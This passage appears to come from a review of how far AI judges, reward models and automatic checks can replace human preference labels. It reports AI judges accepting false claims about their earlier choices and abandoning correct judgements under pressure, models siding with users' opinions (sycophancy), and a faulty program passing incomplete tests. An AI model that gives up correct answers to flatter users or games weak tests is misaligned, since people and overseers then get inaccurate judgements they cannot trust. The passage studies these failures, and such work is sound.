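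Wu tested whether AI judges defend their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and then received a follow-up message. In one version, the message calmly and falsely stated that the judge had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The judge's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, so it could find the mistake by looking back. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

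In another version, the message correctly stated the judge's choice but pressed the judge to change it. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. Judges that could correctly report their choice still abandoned it under pressure.

The 91.4% was measured by arguing with the judge, which nobody does in ordinary labelling, so it does not show how many AI labels are wrong. It is more relevant when the judge can see someone's opinion, such as when a user in the conversation insists that an answer is right. The tested models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and newer judges may be harder to sway.

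AI judges can also misjudge what people prefer when the best answer depends on who is asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models correctly predicted people's strong preferences only 58.8% of the time on average, even with notes about each person. AI judges and reward models also chose personalised answers much more often than the people did. Replacing those people with AI judges would have removed the human inconsistency but added a bias towards personalised answers that the judges share.

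Dividing the work between AI and people, as Jain and colleagues did, is a more promising way to use AI judges. It worked because the AI fact-checker's confidence was a good indicator of its accuracy, and because people did better than the AI where its confidence was low. A developer would need to check that both conditions hold for their own task, using labels that came from neither the AI judges nor the ordinary raters.

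### Rewards that a program can check

When software can check a calculation or test a piece of code, the label doesn't depend on a rater who might be swayed by a confident tone or misclick when tired. But someone still has to choose the tests, and a faulty program can pass incomplete tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The remedy is to write better tests, which is usually easier than correcting the biases of thousands of raters.

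Automatic checks can also miss qualities they don't measure, such as whether a correct proof is possible to follow or working code is easy to maintain. Training on checkable answers does not necessarily remove sycophancy elsewhere, since OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions more often after a stage of such training.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. A program can check that a reply to a grieving person is under 200 words and includes a working phone number, but a human still has to judge whether the reply is kind.
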